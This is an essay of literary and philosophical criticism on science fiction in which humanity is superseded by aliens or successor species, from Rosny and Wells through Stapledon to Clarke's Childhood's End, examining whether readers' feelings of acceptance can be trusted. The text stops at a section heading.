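# Science fiction in which alien minds supersede humanity, and whether the intuitions it produces can be trusted

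## Supersession and the judgements it calls for

Science fiction writers have imagined the end of human primacy for well over a century. In some of their stories, people evolve into a different species. In others, a larger mind absorbs them or a rival form of life takes over the Earth. In all of these cases, which can be called supersession, humanity loses its place as the bearer of the future to something else, the successor. Many such stories end in terror or war, but some end quietly and leave the reader feeling that the change was acceptable, perhaps even right. Whether to trust that feeling is a question about literature as much as about ethics, because the reader knows the successor only through the author's description.

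One of the earliest quiet endings is in J.-H. Rosny aîné's *La Mort de la Terre* (The Death of the Earth, 1910), set on a far-future Earth that has lost its oceans. The last people live in a few oases, ration births, and resort to mass suicide when resources run short. The ferromagnetics, an iron-based form of life that looks like moving patches of lichen, are spreading around them and draw the iron out of human blood. While the hero, Targ, is away finding traces of water in a deep cave, the ground gives way at home and buries his wife and all the children. His sister takes a fatal drug. Alone on Earth, Targ thinks back over the history of life, from the warm primitive sea to the human reign, the fiercest and the last. Then he refuses the drug, walks out into the oasis and lies down among the ferromagnetics. Vernier (1975), in *The SF of J.H. Rosny the Elder*, translated the story's last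 sentence as "Then, humbly, some particles of the last human life entered the New Life."

A reader who has followed Targ this far may well feel that this was all right. That feeling is an acceptance intuition: an unreasoned judgement, on reading or imagining a case, that humanity's replacement would be acceptable. It is not obvious what the feeling is about. If it is about the ferromagnetics, Rosny has given the reader very little evidence to support it. The critic Terry Harpold points out in *Other Kingdoms* that nobody in the story seems to have spent much time investigating whether the ferromagnetics are aware of themselves or only respond to chemicals, and that nothing suggests they notice Targ's sacrifice. Earlier in the book, Targ and his sister fly over them and reflect that these slow, pitiful-looking things are the victors, whose descendants will one day have admirable thoughts,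 but the two could have observed nothing to support such high praise.

A reader's feeling that humanity's replacement is acceptable might be about the writing rather than the successor. "Humbly" describes Targ's attitude, or the narrator's, and the capital letters on New Life amount to a welcome. Harpold hears in the passage "a note of decidedly human aspiration". A flat report of the same event would say that an iron-eating growth of unknown sentience drained the last man, and after that there were no people. Probably far fewer readers would find that version acceptable, though nothing in the story has changed.

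The characters don't help much in deciding. Vernier says that the last men accept the life that will replace them, but their reactions vary. At the oasis of the Red Lands, the dying tell Targ how sweet it is to die and how mad their ancestors were to persist in a world no longer theirs, but they have already taken the drug. They talk about release and never mention the ferromagnetics. Targ finds their resignation horrifying and keeps hoping until he has nobody left to hope for. A reader who accepts the ending may be sharing the relief of the dying that their suffering is over, rather than welcoming a successor.

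### Descent, absorption and displacement

In descent, our descendants become something else. An early and gloomy example is H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), in which the Eloi and Morlocks are two degenerate species descended from Victorian society. In absorption, people merge into a larger mind, often a group mind, a single consciousness made up of many linked individuals, as at the end of Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953). In displacement, outsiders take our place, as in Thomas Disch's *The Genocides* (1965), where aliens remake the Earth's ecology and treat people as pests. Outsiders can also arise on Earth, as the ferromagnetics did. They count as outsiders because they have no human ancestors.

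The form of supersession determines what carries over from humanity. Descent keeps an unbroken line of parents and children, and most people can wish their grandchildren well without insisting on a resemblance. It is harder to say how much descendants can change before this attitude no longer makes sense. We also descend from something in the primitive sea, and it would be odd to claim that things turned out well for that creature because we exist. In absorption, the people themselves may survive, or only their memories may, and a writer can leave it unclear which. Displacement carries nothing over, so a reader who accepts it has to do so for the successor's own sake.

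Writers also blur the forms, which affects how an ending feels. *La Mort de la Terre* is plain displacement until its last pages. Then Targ reflects that what remains of his flesh descends unbroken from the first living things, and when his particles pass into the New Life, the takeover begins to seem like a continuation of that descent. Judging by Rosny's account of the ferromagnetics, what passes to them is iron from his blood, without any of his memories or values.

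### Goodness, compensation and permission

Someone who accepts a supersession may be making any of three judgements: that the successor's future is good (goodness), that it makes up for the loss of ours (compensation), or that it is permissible for someone to bring the change about (permission). Writers seldom distinguish them. A future can be good without making up for what was lost, just as a handsome new building may be worse than the one that burned down on the same site. A change can also be better on balance even though nobody had the right to impose it.

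In Octavia Butler's Xenogenesis novels (1987–1989), the three judgements can differ. Endersby (2022) describes the bargain in *Aliens in Science Fiction*, a Gresham College lecture. An alien people, the Oankali, rescue the survivors of a nuclear war and alter them so that they can have children only by mixing with Oankali. One of the aliens makes a woman named Lilith pregnant without asking her, and promises a daughter who will be beautiful and free of deadly conflicts. If the promise is true, a reader can agree that the daughter's life will be good and still doubt that any number of such daughters makes up for there being no more human children. Another reader may think that they do make up for it, since the Oankali are certain that unaltered humans would destroy themselves again, but still hold that the choice belonged to Lilith.

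Robert Charles Wilson's *The Harvest* (1993) has the opposite difficulty. Visitors offer immortality to anyone who will let alien cells into their body, and most people accept. According to *Aliens*, the SF Encyclopedia's survey of the theme (updated 2025), it stays unclear whether they get what they were promised, or whether it is worth what they give up. They have consented, as far as anyone can without knowing the terms, but whether the outcome is good remains in doubt.

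In *Les Xipéhuz* (1887), a much older story also by Rosny, prehistoric tribes face a race of living minerals whose territory keeps growing. Bakhoûn, a sort of early scientist, works out how to kill them. He believes that human survival requires it but, as the SF Encyclopedia notes, he also bitterly laments that another intelligent species has to die for it. He treats the killing as permissible without claiming that the human gain compensates for the loss.

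Permission has the ugliest history of the three. Wells had studied under the biologist Thomas Huxley, and Endersby says Wells absorbed the lesson that fitter species invariably replace less-developed ones. People of the time used the same argument to excuse attacks on what they called inferior races. In the opening pages of *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Wells reminds readers that European immigrants waged a war of extermination on the Tasmanians, and asks what right his readers have to complain if the Martians do the same. The novel's Martians really are more intelligent than humans, but hardly anyone finishes the book thinking that this entitles them to the Earth.

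Permission barely comes up in *La Mort de la Terre*, because humanity dies out as the planet dries and nobody chooses the ferromagnetics to replace it. That may be part of why the ending is so easy to accept. If one of the oasis engineers planned to breed ferromagnetics to speed up the replacement, the ending would lose much of its calm.

### From invaders to partners

Before readers could accept aliens as successors, writers had to stop treating them mainly as monsters, which took about half a century. Wells's Martians set the pattern for the invader, and the American pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s copied it, often ending with the aliens' extermination. Stanley Weinbaum broke with this pattern in "A Martian Odyssey" (1934), whose ostrich-like Tweel is cleverer than the human hero and unfailingly loyal. During the Second World War writers turned to the difficulties of contact. In Murray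 Leinster's "First Contact" (1945) two ships meet in deep space and neither crew dares reveal anything to the other. According to the SF Encyclopedia, writers turned sharply after the atomic bomb towards aliens who surpass people in wisdom and morality as well as in technology. The film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) is one example. Endersby finds early forebears of the saviour alien in another Wells novel, *The First Men in the Moon* (1901), whose ant-like Selenites have abolished war and hunger, though their system has drawbacks. By the 1960s *Star Trek* had made aliens into colleagues. Fredric Brown's "Arena" (1944) had treated the meeting of human and alien as a test of which could destroy the other, and the series changed the ending when it adapted the story in 1967.

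Many writers went the other way. Stanisław Lem doubted from 1946 onwards that people could communicate with aliens at all, and Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979) brought the monster back to the cinema. But the postwar turn is the important one for supersession, because it began when writers came to doubt their own species. Clifford Simak's "Immigrant" (1954) portrays humans as children beside the inhabitants of the planet Kimon, and as too vain to admit it. In Robert Heinlein's *Have Spacesuit – Will Travel* (1958), an intergalactic tribunal is inclined to reject humanity altogether. Targ, in his last thoughts, likewise remembers man as a prodigious destroyer of life. A reader who comes to accept a successor in this mood may be judging humans, and would judge them the same way whatever the successor was.

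### Human shape and human mind

Writers have found it much easier to invent a strange body than a strange mind. The heroes of Hal Clement's *Mission of Gravity* (1953) are the Mesklinites, centipede-like creatures who live on a planet where gravity is three times Earth's at the equator and nearly 700 times at the poles. The SF Encyclopedia credits Clement with more scientific care than any of his predecessors, but says his aliens "still think very much like humans". Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves* (1972) has a parallel universe with different physical laws, yet its inhabitants are quite easy to talk to. Science fiction fans call such creatures "humans in funny suits". The general term is anthropomorphism, which means giving human traits to a non-human thing. The traits that matter here are feelings, motives and values.

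In the preface to *La Mort de la Terre*, Rosny says that he likes to invent creatures that are mineral or made of some matter other than ours, whereas Wells prefers living things that closely resemble those we know. That comparison concerns bodies, and critics disagree about how alien the minds are, even in the case of the Xipéhuz, which look like translucent cones. Harpold finds no anthropomorphic qualities in them, and Vernier thinks communication with them is impossible. Yet Harpold also reports that Bakhoûn deciphers part of their signalling, and according to the SF Encyclopedia, he observes recognizable and even admirable behaviour among them. If that account is right, a reader can respect the Xipéhuz for partly human reasons despite their inhuman shape.

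An alien's shape does affect how audiences feel about it. In the early space operas spider-like and octopus-like aliens were reliably nasty, while gentle ones tended to resemble people, mammals or birds. Clarke played on this when he made the benevolent Overlords of *Childhood's End* look like devils. But learning more about an alien's mind can reverse the audience's sympathies, even though its body stays the same. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* that Endersby describes, miners hunt the Horta, a silicon-based creature that has been killing them. The alien officer Mr Spock makes telepathic contact and learns that the miners have been destroying its eggs. Gene Roddenberry, who created the series, said that once viewers understood the Horta "it wasn't just a monster – it was someone". They had understood that it was a parent defending its young, a motive any viewer would recognise. In Terry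 Carr's "The Dance of the Changer and the Three" (1968), the Loarra destroy a human mining colony that they had earlier approved. They are much harder to side with, because the reasons they give are nonsense to human ears.

If sympathy depends this much on a recognisable mind, acceptance of a successor may too. The inflation claim is that human-like portrayals of aliens make people readier to accept a non-human future than they would be if they pictured realistic alien minds. This relies on both a claim about readers and a guess about what real alien minds would be like, either of which could be wrong.

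Two of the cases count against the claim. Wells gave his Martians envy and a colonial policy, both of which are human, yet they remain the model of the alien that readers want to see beaten. So the claim can hold at most for portrayals with the traits people like in each other, such as loyalty or care for the young. The ferromagnetics win some acceptance with no visible mind. Perhaps Targ's sobs and the promise of admirable thoughts supply the human element in that story, in which case human-like writing inflates acceptance even where the alien is not human-like. Or perhaps some readers can accept a successor that is nothing like them, and the claim is wrong about those readers.

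## Stapledon: species after species, and a cosmic mind

Rosny gave his readers almost no view of the successor's mind. Twenty years later, Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) let a successor tell the whole story. The narrator belongs to the eighteenth and last human species, which lives on Neptune two billion years from now. He claims to be dictating the book into the brain of an author of our own age, who believes he is inventing it. We are the First Men, and our civilisation collapses in the early chapters. The narrator describes our whole history as one of the moments when the human spirit stirred in its sleep.

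In his preface, Stapledon denied that he was prophesying, hoped that the League of Nations would prevent the disasters in his early chapters, and said he had imagined our self-destruction "for aesthetic purposes". He thought that picturing the far future might help us "mould our hearts to entertain new values" and get used to the certainty that more developed minds would find many of our ideals puerile. He called the book an attempt at myth, and defined a true myth as a story that expresses the highest admirations possible within a culture. By that definition, his successor species represent what a thoughtful person in 1930 could most admire. He wasn't guessing what minds unlike ours would want, so a reader who warms to these species may be warming to the best hopes of Stapledon's own generation.

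### Eighteen kinds of "Men"

The First Men ruin themselves, and after a long dark age a second species evolves, in which Stapledon makes altruism a normal passion. Some later species design their successors. The Third Men make the Fourth, who are giant brains, and the Fourth design the Fifth. The Sixth are a stunted remnant on Venus. After some two hundred million years of rising and falling civilisations, their descendants breed the winged Seventh. Flightless offspring of the Seventh produce the Eighth, who design the Ninth to live on Neptune, where the Eighth could go outside only briefly, in steel diving suits. Eight more species follow before the narrator's own.

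This is supersession by descent, and Stapledon's vocabulary makes it feel closer to growing up than to dying out. Boyarkina (2025), in *Posthumanism and Transhumanism in Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, observes that each species differs radically from the others, but enough carries over for Stapledon to keep the word "Men" and change only the number. Part of this effect comes from the word itself, because the narrator doesn't apply it to all who share the ancestry. In Standard Ebooks' *Humanity on Venus*, the novel's thirteenth chapter, one branch of the Fifth Men's degenerate descendants becomes a race of seal-like hunters who rule the ocean for many million years. They come from the same stock as the Sixth Men, but the narrator calls them submen, gives them no number, and reports their extinction in one clause. A more human race, annoyed at their success in fishing, "harpooned them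 out of existence", and nobody mourns them.

The episode oddly resembles the book's origin. De Abaitua writes in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* that Stapledon had his first vision of man's whole future while looking at a colony of seals off Anglesey, and wonders whether Stapledon saw blurred human faces in theirs.

The narrator doesn't approve of a species just for being intelligent, either. The Fourth Men are the cleverest beings yet, but they wipe out the animals and perish in a war with the people they created. Boyarkina describes them as egoists who cared no more for men and women than for material in a test tube, and takes them as Stapledon's demonstration that a successor created with good intentions can still be a failure. The species that Stapledon treats as successes combine curiosity with affection for one another and a kind of reverence towards the universe.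 So he does apply some standard when he ranks species as higher or lower, and most readers would recognise these traits as a fair list of what is best in people.

The Fifth Men meet that standard in full. Machines do all their drudgery, and anyone can put on a flying suit and wander about the sky. Telepathy gives each of them at least a slight acquaintance with ten thousand million others, so that the species resembles, in Stapledon's phrase, "a vast club or college". Now and then they spend a decade hunting with flint weapons on a continent they have kept wild, because they believe it does them good. A reader in 1930 would have enjoyed all this too. But the narrator says that what really raises the Fifth Men above us is something he can't describe, since their highest interests lie as far beyond our grasp as ours lie beyond an ape's. Stapledon shows the reader the flying suits, but he only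 stipulates this higher superiority, which is true in the story because he says so. The narrator isn't impartial, either. In the sequel, *Last Men in London* (1932), he calls his own species "a more glorious mankind".

The Martians, who invade in the time of the Second Men, are the nearest thing in the book to a successor from outside, but they don't get this treatment. They first appear over the Hindu Kush as a thousand tiny green cloudlets, and later they mass into huge jellies that flatten cities. Radiation links them into a group mind, which mistakes radio transmitters for the intelligence that runs the Earth. The Martians despise these wretched immobile things of glass and metal, and they treat the people as mere machinery. Stapledon is satirizing the habit of judging other minds by one's own. The narrator is just as scornful of the Martians. He says their union works by cancelling the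 differences between individuals, which makes the group mind inferior to a single good one. The Fifth Men's telepathy, by contrast, enriches each mind with all the others without creating a further mind. Stapledon clearly didn't think that merging is good in itself, although he later gives the Last Men a group mind and treats it as their greatest achievement.

The Martians lose, but microscopic Martian units that live in human tissue give the Fifth Men their telepathy. The narrator counts this Martian inheritance as human from then on.

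### The killing on Venus

In the twelfth chapter of the Standard Ebooks edition, humanity supersedes another species. The moon is falling towards the Earth, and the Fifth Men have less than ten million years to leave. They could redesign themselves to suit another planet, but they find the idea repugnant because it would probably mean sacrificing their own brilliant constitution. Stapledon writes calmly about one species giving way to another, yet the most admirable species so far declines to do it. They choose to remake Venus instead, and begin splitting its ocean into hydrogen and oxygen to give themselves air, but the machinery starts to explode.

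Stapledon calls the ocean's inhabitants Venerians. The most advanced of them are the size and shape of a swordfish and live on the energy of radioactive atoms. They have cities of something like coral and speak by snapping their claws. They also fight wars, and frantically produce goods that they then destroy or neglect. At certain seasons three of them grow luminous, sway and press together, and tear one another to pieces. The human observers first suspect that this is sex, then sacrifice, and finally decide that it is probably unintelligible to any human mind. All the humans' attempts to negotiate with the Venerians fail.

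The Fifth Men ask what right they have to be on Venus, and remember that the Martians, who once did the same to humanity, no doubt thought themselves nobler too. But if they stay at home, humanity dies. They also judge the Venerians inferior in mental range. They grant that the Venerians might be superior in ways humans can't perceive, but answer that the same argument would protect jellyfish and microbes, so one has to judge on the evidence available. The Venerians are also doomed anyway, because the radioactive atoms are running out. The debate ends when the new oxygen starts slowly burning the sea creatures alive, and the Fifth Men build submarines and kill the entire native fauna to end their suffering.

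Several of these steps are weak. The comparison to jellyfish fails because the Venerians build cities, and the Fifth Men have already conceded that they are obviously intelligent. The Fifth Men can't understand Venerian minds by empathic inference, which means predicting another mind by imagining oneself in its place, and they count this failure against the Venerians. The appeal to mercy comes from the people who caused the suffering. The claim that the Venerians were doomed anyway is weak because the Fifth Men were doomed too. Necessity is a better argument, and many readers will feel its force, but at most it shows that destroying the Venerians was permissible. It cannot show that human survival compensates for their loss, which nobody on either side could measure.

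The narrator describes two moods after the killing. One is a haunting guilt. In the other, people hold that the killing was "terrible, but right", since the sailors had come to admire and even love the natives while destroying them, and this mood refines the "spiritual hearing" of the whole species. Rosny's Bakhoûn also grieved for the minds he had to kill, but he never claimed that killing them had improved him. The narrator seems to favour the second mood, since he calls the guilt unreasoning. But the guilt lasts, and it saps the settlers' confidence just as heat and plague strike them. Within some thousands of years the Fifth Men are reduced to a few island tribes that have burnt their books and forgotten how they came there.

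Readers may hardly miss the Venerians, none of whom speaks or has a motive that anyone can follow. Stapledon's humans can be in the wrong and still keep the reader's sympathy throughout. The inflation claim holds that readers welcome a successor too readily when its mind is recognisable. They may also pity a victim too little when its mind is not.

### Acceptance at a height

Several species in the book also have to face loss, and they reach acceptance by different routes. The Fifth Men did so through discipline. Long before the moon began to fall, they had understood that all minds must one day vanish from the universe, and they trained themselves to find this beautiful. They never came to prefer it, but they "accepted as right" what "in their own hearts they still felt grievously wrong". They believed that the universe must be noble, so whatever happened in it must somehow be fitting. When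 new evidence suggested that the past might still exist, some of them pointed out that nobody had ever directly perceived the excellence of vanishing and that people had only inferred it from their belief in a noble universe. The orthodox had built their whole culture on learning to accept loss, but they could not accept this challenge and planned to destroy the dissenters before thinking better of it.

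The Seventh Men achieve detachment by flying. They are small, bat-like people, probably the most carefree in the book. On the ground they are sober and mildly bored. In the air they look on everything, including the death of a friend, with "detached aesthetic delight", though the grief may kill them after they land. In their own psychology, the ecstasy is a sort of fever. Their kindness leads to their downfall. They spare some flightless infants, hoping to raise better biologists, but these grow up resentful, take over the planet and make laws to mutilate or destroy winged children. About a million fliers escape to a barren island. Mothers and other relatives have already smothered the babies too young to fly. The leaders tell the crowd that it is time to die, and ask them to see the beauty of it. The people wail because they can't see it yet, but they know they will once they are in the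 air. They take off, lose their sorrow, and fly two by two into a volcano. Even the children go with zest, though the narrator remarks that they would have been terrified on the ground.

Stapledon never settles whether the fliers see more truly in the air or on the ground. The same doubt applies to his readers, who also see events from a great height. In the introduction the narrator compares his method to crossing a continent by aeroplane. He covers a million years as an ordinary historian covers one, and from that height he can't see the people below. He promises to come down from time to time and meet individuals, but he stays up for most of the two billion years. Distance had also affected how Stapledon himself saw the First World War, in which he drove an ambulance. De Abaitua says that he described the war seen from afar as almost a thing of beauty. In July 1918, with the fighting all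 round him, he wrote in his diary that he was "ashamed ashamed" to have left for dead a man who was only wounded.

The Last Men are calm by nature, but Stapledon has them lose that calm. In Standard Ebooks' *The Last of Man*, the closing chapter, a star becomes disordered and the disorder spreads to others. The narrator's people work out that the sun will follow and that nothing near it will survive beyond about thirty thousand years. At first they respond well. They come to see human history as "a completed work of art" and admire it for its tragic end as well as for its promise. For one Neptunian year they all join in a single mind, and they come out of it with a new peace. Then they begin to make artificial spores that the sun's radiation will blow towards other stars. The spores carry no memories and will not grow into people. Any that take root will have only a bias towards "the essentials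 of human nature". The narrator accepts that this is not survival, because all the stored experience of the eighteen species must sink into oblivion.

The narrator speaks again twenty thousand years later, when radiation has damaged everyone's brain. The common mind is gone, and murder, cruelty and war have returned. The Last Men had almost forgotten, he says, that their dispassion "has a physiological basis". They now find their fate merely hideous, and see no beauty in man being roasted alive after so long a struggle, "like a trapped mouse, for the entertainment of a lunatic". The narrator considers whether sickness has made them lose sight of what they understood when healthy, but he doesn't trust that explanation, because "we cannot feel sure that we really were more enlightened". As with the fliers, acceptance changes with the condition of the body, and nobody in the book can compare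 the two views fairly.

The youngest of the Last Men makes the final speech. He says that the best thing for man is that the universe should use him, but at once asks whether it really does, whether human agony makes the Whole more beautiful, and whether the Whole is beautiful at all. He can't tell, so he falls back on the smaller claim that man at least is music, and that "it is very good to have been man". He gives up the idea that something later will make up for the end of humanity, and holds only that humanity was good while it lasted.

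Stapledon supports the speech with a theory of time in which past events exist eternally and the Last Men can enter them, so extinction doesn't cancel what went before. But the theory preserves the suffering of the trapped mouse as well as the music. Canavan (2016), in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration*, finds the abrupt shift from despair to this speech "more like denial than proper psychological acceptance". That judgement is a little harsh, because the speaker raises most of the sceptic's questions himself, though he leaves them unanswered.

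### From a marriage to a cosmic mind

In *Star Maker*, his second history of the future, Stapledon (1937) replaced the superior narrator with a married Englishman who goes out on to a hill one night feeling bitter and finds himself travelling bodiless among the stars. On the opening pages he thinks about his marriage. He and his wife have grown into each other "in intricate symbiosis", and for all their quarrels they make up a "larger, more conscious life than either alone". Most of the unions that follow, up to the mind of the whole cosmos, are larger versions of this one. Few readers would welcome absorption into a group mind without preparation, and Stapledon prepares them with the everyday details of a marriage, such as socks to darn and letters to answer.

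The traveller's first stop is a planet much like the Earth, whose people live mainly by taste and smell. After some years he manages to share the body of a man called Bvalltu. Their minds join and travel on together, taking in new members from world after world. With each new member, Canavan explains, the group gains the empathy it needs to enter stranger kinds of life. Telepathy removes the obstacle that defeated the Fifth Men on Venus, because the travellers feel what an alien feels and don't have to guess. Stapledon has stipulated that understanding is possible, and in every case the travellers find a conscious mind to understand.

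Stapledon's aliens have varied bodies but familiar troubles. They include living ships, plant people who commune with the divine by day and do their business by night, and flocks of birds that think as one creature and may merge for good if they fly too close to another flock. Canavan, following the critic Fredric Jameson, reads each planet as one possible relation between individual and community. Among starfish-like creatures who live in colonies on the sea floor, for example, communism comes naturally and the utopian dream is to be alone. Canavan also notes that the narrator stays recognisably human even after he has become a multitude of beings utterly unlike us, and that he never turns frightening or loses the ability to talk to his readers. A mind made of a thousand species would presumably be harder to follow than this narrator.

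The most important of the aliens are the symbiotes, pairs of fish-like and spider-like creatures whose species once fought for control of their world and later became partners. Each mature pair thinks together while remaining two individuals, again on the model of a good marriage. When mad empires spread across the galaxy and subdue every world they reach, some of the advanced worlds choose to be destroyed rather than fight, because they believe a victory won by killing would ruin whatever made them worth saving. The symbiotes eventually use their telepathic powers to pacify the empires and make them sane.

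This is the hardest case of willing loss in either book. The doomed worlds consent to their own end, which the Venerians never did, and Stapledon, who was campaigning for peace and disarmament at the time, plainly admires them. But the story protects them from the worst consequence of their choice, because without the symbiotes they would have handed the galaxy to the empires. The rescue is itself a problem, since it changes the minds of whole populations that hadn't asked for it. Stapledon finished the preface in March 1937, when fascism was, as he put it, growing bolder abroad. His biographer, Robert Crossley, reads the sequence as a parable in which a defensive league of sane worlds resists a mass neurosis badly. Readers who lived through the next few years might have seen the martyrs' non-resistance differently.

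A galactic utopia follows, then a war with the stars, which are alive but so alien that the citizens of the galaxy took ages to notice. Wider and wider minds form, until the narrator belongs to a mind of the whole cosmos. Along the way, humanity dies out. Stapledon gives the entire story of *Last and First Men* one paragraph and dismisses it as "a seemingly barren and negligible effort". He doesn't mention the spores, and Canavan points out that Stapledon rules out any chance that the other peoples of the galaxy grew from them. So nothing human survives, except that other beings also seek knowledge and love one another. The reader is hardly troubled by this, perhaps because by this stage "we" has long meant something much larger than people.

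Contempt for humanity may also help produce these intuitions, as it may in the postwar stories of wiser aliens. Early in his journey, the traveller looks down on the Earth and sees a lovely globe that "teemed with vermin". In lecture notes from the late 1940s, which Canavan found in the Liverpool archive, Stapledon offered his audience a choice between a new sense of purpose and "suicide of the species (and good riddance!)".

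At the climax, the cosmic mind meets its creator, the Star Maker, whom it had hoped to find loving. He does love his creatures, in a way, and he feels everything they feel. But he also takes a cruel delight in their horrors, and both feelings are subordinate to the colder interest of an artist contemplating his work. The narrator is appalled "that this should be the upshot of all our lives", but immediately adds, "And yet I worshipped!"

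The narrator had already worshipped before he met the Star Maker. On the hill in the first chapter, when he has seen only the night sky, he is "irrationally" seized with worship, though intellectually he finds only darkness beyond the stars. So the meeting can't be what justifies his worship, which came before the evidence and survives evidence that ought to have damaged it. The acceptance of the Fifth Men had the same history. In notes for a talk in 1934, Stapledon wrote that an end to all life in the universe shouldn't grieve us, and that he wanted the cosmic drama to be enjoyed by someone: "God? Man? Another?" He seems to have needed the tragedy to have an audience, and to have cared less who the audience was.

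The traveller in *Star Maker* becomes the mind of the universe for an evening, then returns to his hill, his home and presumably his wife. He is still himself and has lost nothing, so his experience is a poor guide to how anyone would regard a permanent merger.

In the preface, Stapledon defends detachment, the attempt to regard human affairs "with as little human prejudice as possible", but says that it is "a mere sham and a snare" if it fails to produce a resolute will to serve humanity. The traveller just about passes this test. On the last page he finds the political struggle of his time strangely urgent, though he now thinks of people as tiny animals working for a little more lucidity before the dark.

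### Lewis, Lem and Wells

C. S. Lewis, the Christian critic and novelist, wrote to a friend in 1938 that *Last and First Men* and an essay by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had spurred him to write *Out of the Silent Planet*. He thought both had a "desperately immoral outlook", which he gave to a physicist in the novel named Weston. Weston flies to Mars and tells its ruler that mankind has the right to take planet after planet and replace whatever lower life it finds there. The ruler asks him what he loves about mankind and concludes that he loves only the seed. The ruler reasons that Weston can't love any particular person, since he was ready to hand over a fellow human to his death, or the human body or mind, since he doesn't mind if his descendants lose both.

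Lewis's questions could fairly be put to the Last Men, whose supreme religious duty is to scatter a seed that won't even grow into people. They could answer that they hope to pass on the essentials of human nature. They also spend their remaining leisure getting to know every past mind they can reach, including the worst, so it isn't true that they love nobody in particular. Nor did Stapledon share Weston's tribal loyalty. In lecture notes that Canavan quotes, he says he is loyal to man only "because Man is the best thing I know", and that if better Martians arrived he would put them first. But on Venus the Fifth Men do exactly what Weston recommends, for much the same reasons, and the narrator comes close to approving of it, so Lewis's charge holds against that chapter. Stapledon's own principle is also less safe than it sounds. Siding with whoever is better requires some way of telling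 who is better, and the Fifth Men show how easily people decide that in their own favour.

Lewis wrote to Arthur C. Clarke in 1943 that *Star Maker* "ends in sheer devil worship". The text gives good grounds for the charge, because the narrator praises a being who he knows enjoys the downfall of the virtuous. In Stapledon's defence, the narrator feels anguish and horror as he does so, never calls the Star Maker good, and goes home to take the human side. But the narrator still worships the Star Maker for his size, regardless of his goodness, and Lewis was objecting to that kind of worship.

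Stanisław Lem, who wrote novels about aliens that nobody can understand, wrote an essay on each of the two books. He considered *Last and First Men* unequalled in science fiction and *Star Maker* a heroic failure. Stapledon had partly conceded this in his preface to *Star Maker*, where he called the book "remarkably bad" by the standards of the novel and a ludicrously inadequate sketch of the whole of things. Canavan's archival research suggests that Stapledon never felt he had succeeded. He wrote draft after draft and returned to the same problem in his later books. One page of his notes for a history of the future is blank except for the heading "How [to] face it all?"

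H. G. Wells made the simplest objection. In June 1937 he wrote to Stapledon that Stapledon was "still trying to get a formula for the whole universe". Wells called himself "more positivist and finite" and said he had given up trying to swallow the Whole years before. If Wells is right, nobody has access to the standpoint from which humanity's end looks fitting, and a novelist who writes from it is making it up. Stapledon answered at once and hardly disputed the objection. He said he couldn't help thinking about the universe as a whole, "even though philosophically it is futile". So he let it come out as myth, which gave him "a sort of emotional stability" that he badly needed in such an age.

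In his 1930 preface, Stapledon hoped to prepare people's hearts for new values, but seven years later he claimed only that the myth steadied him. It may well steady readers too, but a story can do that whether or not the species that succeed humanity in it deserve to.

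## Clarke: the children of Childhood's End

Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953) also ends with individuals dissolving into a vast mind. Stapledon let a merged mind tell its own story, but Clarke tells his from outside it. The individuals are human children, and the people they leave behind never learn what became of them. Readers still disagree about whether the ending is happy.

### A century of good government

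The story opens in the 1970s, with American and Soviet teams racing to send the first ships to the Moon. Before either can launch, huge alien ships stop above the world's main cities, and the two leading engineers realise they have lost the race by millennia. The aliens, whom people call the Overlords, rule through the United Nations. Their Supervisor, Karellen, deals with the Secretary-General, Rikki Stormgren, but stays out of sight. The Overlords end war, hunger and most disease, and they hardly ever punish anyone. At a bullfight they make every spectator feel the bull's pain. When dissidents kidnap Stormgren, Karellen briefly paralyses them, frees his friend and does nothing more to them.

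After fifty years Karellen shows himself. He looks like the Devil, with leathery wings, little horns and a barbed tail, and he carries a human child on each arm. By now people are so used to the Overlords that only a few faint.

The peace has drawbacks. Karellen bans travel beyond the Earth and tells people that they may one day possess the planets, but that "the stars are not for Man". Hardly anyone creates serious art, and science declines because it seems futile to spend a lifetime on secrets the Overlords probably uncovered ages ago. Some people move to an island colony called New Athens to revive the old independence. Samuelson (1973), in *Childhood's End: A Median Stage of Adolescence?*, observes that even the colonists see no real value in their own creations, and that the Overlords use the island to watch the most gifted children.

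This stagnation probably makes the ending easier to accept. A reader may feel that humanity had little left to lose, but the Overlords had already taken away its reasons to discover anything. Cox-Strong's *Utopian Wasteland* calls the golden age a façade that hides the Overlords' apocalyptic intentions for the Earth. That is a harsh description of a century without war, though the Overlords did conceal their purpose throughout.

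### What happens to the children

George and Jean Greggson live in New Athens with their son Jeffrey and baby daughter Jennifer. After narrowly escaping a tidal wave, Jeffrey begins to dream of other planets. One night Jean hears a strange, shifting rhythm from the nursery. She finds Jennifer's rattle beating by itself in mid-air, while the baby lies smiling with her fingers clasped. George asks an Overlord named Rashaverak what they should do about the children. "Enjoy them while you may," Rashaverak says. "They will not be yours for long."

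Soon the parents have nothing left to do for their children. The LitCharts study guide to *Childhood's End* describes how Jeffrey's dreams continue into his waking life, while Jennifer, who never moves, seems to feed herself. The change spreads through all the world's children, and Karellen compares this to crystals forming in a saturated solution. He waits until now to broadcast why he came. People were about to develop psychic powers that could have destroyed them, and an immense intelligence called the Overmind sent the Overlords to bring humanity safely through the change. The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own, partly to protect them from their parents. No more human babies are born. Many of the adults kill themselves, and the people of New Athens blow up their island.

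Jan Rodricks, a young physicist, has missed all this. He stowed away on an Overlord ship to see their home planet, and because he travelled at nearly the speed of light, eighty years have passed on Earth when he returns. He is now the last man alive. The Overlords show him the children, who are naked and filthy and moving in an endless dance. Their faces are "emptier than the faces of the dead" and show no more feeling than "a snake or an insect". The Overlords have analysed the dance for years and found no meaning in it. In an instant the children destroy every plant and animal around them, and the Overlords can only suggest that other minds may have disturbed the children.

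When the children begin to play with the Moon's rotation, the Overlords decide to leave. Jan stays to report by radio what he sees. A pillar of fire rises and spreads into a curtain like an aurora. He feels lighter as gravity weakens, and then the ground becomes transparent. The children use up the Earth to power their departure. Six billion kilometres away, Karellen watches his screen go dark, and after a time he turns his back on the Sun.

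### Two kinds of alien

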